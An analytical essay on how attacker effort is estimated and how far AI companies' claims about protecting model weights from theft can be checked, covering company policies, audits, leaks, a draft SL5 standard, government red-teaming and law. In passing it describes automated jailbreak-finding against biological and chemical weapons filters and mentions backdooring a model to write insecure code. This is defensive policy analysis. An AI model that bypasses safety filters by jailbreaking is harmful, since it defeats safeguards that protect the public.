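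If four barriers each take an attacker 30 days to get past, the calculated work factor is 120 days. But if the attacker can find a flaw in the server-management software in five days, and that flaw leads straight to the storage server, the true work factor is five days. The company can add a fifth 30-day barrier and raise the calculated total to 150 days without changing the true figure.

Address-space randomisation loads parts of a program at random places in memory, so an attacker who wants to hijack the program has to guess where they are. Each extra bit of randomness doubles the average number of guesses, but the number of bits measures the attacker's effort only if there is no easier way to find the addresses. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues showed that guessing defeated the 16 bits then available on many systems in an average of 216 seconds. Newer systems use far more bits, but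 a second flaw that reveals a single memory address can reduce the guesses to one.

People who build effort models could reply that a system's designer has to choose between two designs anyway, and that a rough comparison is better than none. LeMay, Ford and colleagues, in *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*, built one of the more detailed models. An analyst lists the steps an attacker could take, such as stealing a password or logging in to an internal network. Each step has a time, a cost, a probability of success and a probability of detection, as well as conditions that must hold before the attacker can try it. A simulated attacker then repeatedly picks the most attractive step:

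attractiveness = *w*_C × cost + *w*_P × payoff + *w*_D × detection

The weights *w* describe the attacker's priorities. LeMay and colleagues gave a nation-state 0.01 for cost, 0.40 for payoff and 0.59 for detection, and a lone hacker 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. The model first converts each quantity to a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores better for the attacker. With invented scores for two ways into the same server, the two attackers choose differently:

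| Route | Cost score | Payoff score | Detection score | Nation-state's total | Lone hacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap but noisy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Expensive but quiet | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

In the real model, the attacker plans several steps ahead and can always choose to do nothing. LeMay and colleagues used it to compare two designs for an industrial control network. One had an extra protected zone between the office and control networks for the operator's stored data.

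The zone made the simulated lone hacker give up on the data, and an ordinary employee lacked the skills to get past it. It didn't affect a disgruntled system administrator, and it only delayed the nation-state, which still got the data. It also didn't affect a simulated terrorist who wanted the control server, because the zone wasn't on the route there.

That is more useful than a single strength rating because it shows which attackers the spending would stop. However, the numbers depend on the analyst. Experts supplied the steps and their costs, and the case study was a demonstration that nobody checked against real attacks. The graph for the simpler network had 18 steps, and the simulation covered 500 minutes. A state could spend longer than that on preliminary research alone, such as reading the operator's job advertisements.

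Bellovin's main point also applies to the model, because its attacker chooses only among steps the analyst has listed. If the easiest route is missing from the graph, the simulated attacker will never take it. The analyst can add a step called "unknown flaw in the firewall" and guess how much effort it takes, which is much like dealing the testers a card. The model can then show how much its results depend on that guess, but it can't provide the true figure.

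Bellovin seems right about absolute figures for large software systems. No one can honestly say that it would cost a state $40 million to copy a particular company's weights. His argument is weaker against comparisons, such as the same team needing two days last year and five months this year. It is also weaker where effort depends on something simpler than the absence of bugs. *Overcoming Markets for Lemons in ICT Products and Services*, a set of slides on work factor, recommends making attackers solve hard problems, preferably ones whose difficulty multiplies, and compares the analysis to the study of how hard ciphers are to break.

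Sometimes a physical limit sets a minimum on the time an attack takes. If the only cable out of the room with the weights can carry one gigabyte a day, a one-terabyte file takes 1,000 days to leave through it, however many flaws the attacker knows. That minimum applies only to the cable, so the company would still have to worry about someone carrying the weights out on a disk.

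## What do AI companies' security claims rest on?

In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, on Anthropic's own scale, which doesn't match RAND's) for its newest model. It reported more than 100 security controls, including one that already limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights.

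An outsider learns from an announcement like this what Anthropic believes it has installed. An auditor could inspect the equipment, confirm that the limit matches the figure in the company's documents, and check the records to see whether anyone had raised it. A red team would try to get the weights out despite the limit. It might find a backup system that nobody had thought to put on the auditor's list, and that copies the weights to another site every night over a connection with no limit.

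Companies cite all of these as evidence of security, but only an attack directly tests whether someone can get in. Weapons officials likewise answered GAO's auditors with a list of controls, which is an announcement rather than a test.

### Which attackers does Anthropic mean?

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to judge whether a model's weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". The attackers in scope included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and states that attack many targets without singling any out. The policy excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

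Eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed this scope by changing a footnote. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. If the company with the weights file adopted the same scope, it couldn't tell its customers that it was safe from a bribed engineer.

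A claim this narrow can be tested. Ten experienced professionals with $1 million are a fair stand-in for the strongest criminals it covers, and a serious commercial test costs about $600,000. Any company could hire a team like that more easily than it could hire a stand-in for a state. If the team spent several months attacking Anthropic and failed, and Anthropic published the rules and the result, the claim would have reasonable support.

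Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But it says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because the world might be less safe if a careful company stopped while others carried on.

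Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. For example, it promises to delay development if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until there is a strong argument, "along the lines of" Anthropic's recommendations, that the risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

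Even the recommendation may be too weak for its stated purpose. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that theft of the weights won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophic harm by anyone, explicitly including teams backed by top-tier states. It suggests that SL4 would probably be enough. But RAND defines SL4 as security against the standard operations of leading intelligence services, and a top-tier state could well make stealing such a model its highest priority. The attack would then be an OC5 operation, which only SL5 is meant to stop.

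Anthropic also publishes a list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the October 2026 edition, Anthropic writes that it hopes and expects its present protections to keep the weights "highly protected against most attackers", but warns that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. The phrase "most attackers" is hard to interpret because amateurs and criminals far outnumber intelligence services. A company could be protected against most attackers and still lose its weights to every capable state that tried to steal them.

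| Anthropic's claim or plan | What would support it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights "highly protected against most attackers" | A hold against testers of stated strength, with the rules and length of the test | The claim and general descriptions of controls |
| Outside experts simulate insider and supply-chain attacks (a non-binding plan from 2024) | Confirmation from the testers, with the scope and results | The plan |
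| A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027 | An audit against the list | The goal and its date, in a redacted roadmap |
| A prototype of isolated working environments | Attacks on the finished version, including its buildings | A short description of the prototype |

Building an isolated network is probably the biggest single step a company could take against foreign hackers. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built small test environments to measure how much isolation slowed its staff down, but not the physical security they would need. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

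Anthropic thinks AI systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it would recommend SL4 at that point. Its deadline for most of the security improvements on its list is July 2027, possibly months later.

### A red-teaming goal that wasn't about theft

In October 2026 Anthropic completed a goal titled "World-class internal red-teaming". According to Anthropic's archive page *Previous goals*, the red-teaming concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its maker has tried to block. Completing the goal is therefore not evidence about the security of the model's weights.

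Anthropic wanted to build an automated system that found ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It compared the system with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of the biological weapons filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the participants took weeks or months.

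This is a good model for a goal about theft, though it does not involve theft itself. Anthropic set a standard in February, named the comparison it would make, and later published the score, although it also judged the comparison itself. The public roadmap has no similar goal for theft. The company could write one, such as "a red team with three simulated zero-days will fail to copy a dummy weights file within 24 weeks", and report the result without describing its network.

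### Who checks the claims?

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each must describe the company's security measures and discuss how effective they are. The contents page of the first report, from February 2026, lists a section on Anthropic's "notable security controls".

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. The company also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns if the public version gives the wrong impression. This helps guard against exaggeration, but few of these employees will know whether an intelligence service could get past the login system.

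An outside review of the report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. A trust that helps to oversee Anthropic can also request a review. Anthropic requires reviewers to be experts in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, which is a different skill from breaking into networks. They receive the report, may ask questions, and have 30 days to comment, but the policy gives them no right to test the company's defences by attacking them.

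About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time, but Anthropic excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review, so the company could pass even if a state had copied its model weights that year.

AI companies could be audited more deeply than they are now. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for these audits, which would examine the risk of model theft among others. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either of the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes at a company can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

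Even the highest level would not be enough for a company worried about attacks by states. The auditor would have ruled out deception by the managers, but the managers could still be wrong about whether their defences work, as the officials in Washington, D.C., were about their voting website.

Other leading companies have made similar claims. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it presented these as recommended levels for the whole field. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed regular third-party audits among the controls for its more dangerous models. A customer cannot tell from this how strong an attacker the controls should withstand.

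### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

According to the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts with the backing of many governments, there was no known publicly confirmed theft of a leading company's model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that the defences work, though a company might reasonably mention it to a customer.

Model weights have leaked publicly before. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within weeks someone had posted them on an internet forum. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an early version of one of Mistral's models, leaked by a customer's employee. These leaks became known because the people responsible published the files. A state that stole weights would want to use them secretly and keep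 its access to the company's systems.

A company may not notice that its secrets are being stolen. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account in May 2022. Google did not discover the uploads until December 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. He was one employee using a fairly simple method, at a company with some of the world's best security staff.

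Anthropic is still improving its ability to detect theft. It has planned decoys, including fake model weights that should set off an alarm when someone accesses them. It also aims to have complete, central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of theft. Until a company has records like these, finding no trace of a thief may mean only that it didn't record the activity that would have revealed one.

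A company that does notice a breach may not disclose it. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions about its technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer information had been taken. Outsiders judging OpenAI's security record didn't know about the breach for more than a year, until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

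Suppose an adviser thinks there is an even chance that a state has already stolen a leading model. Suppose also that a company would detect 40% of such thefts, and that half of those it detected would become public. In 100 such cases, there would be 50 thefts, of which the company would detect 20 and the public would hear about 10. The public would hear nothing in the other 90 cases, and in 40 of those a state would have the weights. If no theft has been reported, the adviser should therefore lower the estimate from 50% to 44%.

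If companies detected 90% of thefts and 90% of those became public, the same lack of reported thefts would lower the adviser's estimate to 16%. These figures are invented, but they show why better detection and a duty to disclose would make a clean record stronger evidence of security.

The law does little to help here. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by an intelligence service might harm nobody for years. In a proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) recommends a broader definition that includes any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. That would be an improvement, but thefts that companies didn't notice would still go unreported.

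### What does the SL5 draft require?

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to describe what a company would need to defend against a state's top-priority operations. They began with the measures that take longest to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, though Thiergart and colleagues note that the people listed don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

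Under the draft, a company would keep its most valuable models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in even more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave would be within a single building and run only tested, digitally signed software. Anyone entering the secure rooms would pass through two sets of locked doors. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting could enter without an escort, and they would always have to go in pairs. Metal shielding would stop the equipment's radio emissions from leaking information.

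The most unusual measure is a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that it works even if nobody notices the theft. They leave each company to set its own limit. Protecting a one-terabyte model for two years would require a limit of about 1.4 gigabytes a day (1,000 gigabytes divided by 730 days). At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 340 million tokens of text a day.

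A busy public service needs to send out far more data than the limit allows. In the example by Rinberg and colleagues, an attacker could hide a terabyte of weights in about a day's replies to customers, so the service must send out at least a terabyte in about a day. It would have to cut its traffic by a factor of 700 or more to meet the limit. This helps explain why the draft is mainly for companies that use their best models internally to automate research. The draft also assumes that the weights are much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave, and says a company would need other controls if that stopped being true.

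Another advantage of the limit is that ordinary engineers can test much of it. They can try to push a dummy file through the connection as fast as possible and measure what comes out. They don't need to imitate a thousand skilled attackers, because the hardware should slow everyone equally. Testers would still have to look for ways around the limit, such as a second cable.

### How would anyone know that a company had met it?

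Thiergart and colleagues say much less about how to test compliance. They built the draft on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, one of which requires companies to "conduct exfiltration tests", which check whether data can get out. NIST leaves the frequency of these tests blank and the draft doesn't fill it in, so each company chooses its own. The draft also doesn't specify who should do the tests, how skilled the testers should be or what help they should get.

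The software requirement has a similar gap. The draft requires testing "appropriate to the nation-state threat model" for programs that run in a Weight Enclave, and refers the reader to another control for details. But the draft's advice under that control is about hardware, such as finding counterfeit parts and checking where components came from. NIST's own text for that control mentions penetration tests only as one of several methods a developer might use.

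The draft doesn't separately require a penetration test of the whole company. It is a partial first version, and the full standard is meant to build on existing rules for classified US government systems, which already include such tests. Companies would therefore probably have to hire testers. But those rules weren't written for an attacker with $1 billion and years to prepare, so the full standard would have to define what counts as a strong enough test.

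The company's own security chief or site manager decides whether its secure buildings comply. The US government certifies its own rooms for secret intelligence to the standard on which the draft is based, but a private company generally can't get that certification without government work. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, since the signer's budget and reputation may depend on the answer.

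It is also unclear whether the defences can work at all. Besides their doubts about private vetting, the authors don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. They also say the best current methods can't reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model. A penetration test could show that one of these measures had failed, but there won't be much detection to test until someone invents a method that works.

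### Should intelligence agencies do the testing?

A government could test whether its AI companies can keep out a foreign intelligence service by asking its own intelligence service to try to break in. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that the United States do this. Its main concern is that an enemy will secretly alter a model, for example so that it writes insecure code for American companies. Altering a model from inside the company requires breaking into many of the same systems as theft does, so the tests would also help show how well the companies are protected against theft.

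Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to get into a company's training data, computing clusters and development systems, while private specialists would be given access and try to corrupt a model. The specialists would work on separate test equipment, because damaging a real training run could cost millions. They would begin with every advantage and lose some each round until the company's defenders could catch them. The company would then know roughly how strong an attacker it can handle.

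One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

The case for the idea is strong because intelligence officers have experience with methods that commercial testers have to guess at, and their employer can lawfully give them access to secret tools. They could examine whether a foreign service could read traffic on a long-distance cable, a question that Thiergart and colleagues leave open and that no testing firm could settle. RAND's benchmark for SL4 already calls for testers with intelligence experience.

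The historical precedent is a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA team attacked US military networks and simulated attacks on critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne credit it with exposing serious weaknesses and eventually leading to the creation of US Cyber Command. The exercise is good evidence that a government test can force officials to act, but the team used only publicly available tools, so it doesn't show what secret methods would add.

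An agency would also have reason to hold those methods back. Using a zero-day in a test could expose it, and the agency could then no longer use it abroad. The agency might therefore attack with its second-best tools, in which case a successful defence would be weaker evidence of security than the agency's reputation suggests. Giving the attackers advantages could partly make up for this, since a referee can simulate a secret exploit without revealing it.

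The agency might have conflicting interests too. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British partner had secretly tapped the private links between Google's data centres. An AI company might reasonably worry that the agency's testers would report most flaws but keep one for later use, and foreign customers would worry even more. An agency that relies on a company's models may also be reluctant to embarrass it.

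Secrecy is probably the greatest difficulty for outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified so that attackers can't use them to find weaknesses, with anonymous lessons shared with the companies that take part. That is sensible for the details. But if the government published nothing, a customer couldn't tell a company that was breached on the first day from one that held out for a year. The agency could publish a short statement for each company, giving the length of the test, the strength of the team, the advantages the team received and whether it reached the weights. A company with a bad result would no doubt object, and a foreign intelligence service might use even a short statement to choose which company to attack first.

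### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the equipment that runs them. It also requires adversarial testing of the model itself. A company could probably meet the testing requirement by paying people to look for jailbreaks, without letting anyone attack its network.

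A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories must set a security goal and name the attackers it covers. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The last group could include states, but the code doesn't name them and lets each company decide which attackers it expects. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, which still would not have covered states' targeted operations.

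The code's list of security measures includes red-teaming and, in at least some circumstances, review by independent outsiders, but it doesn't specify how skilled the testers must be. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might turn the code into a policy. It provides sample wording and leaves sections blank for each company to complete. Companies could fill in these sections very differently and still sign the code in good faith.

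California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against "internal or external parties" and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It punishes false statements, but it doesn't require an outside penetration test or mention attackers of any particular strength.

European banking law is much more specific than the EU code or the California law. It requires threat-led tests, and neither of the others places a similar duty on a company that holds the weights of a leading AI model.
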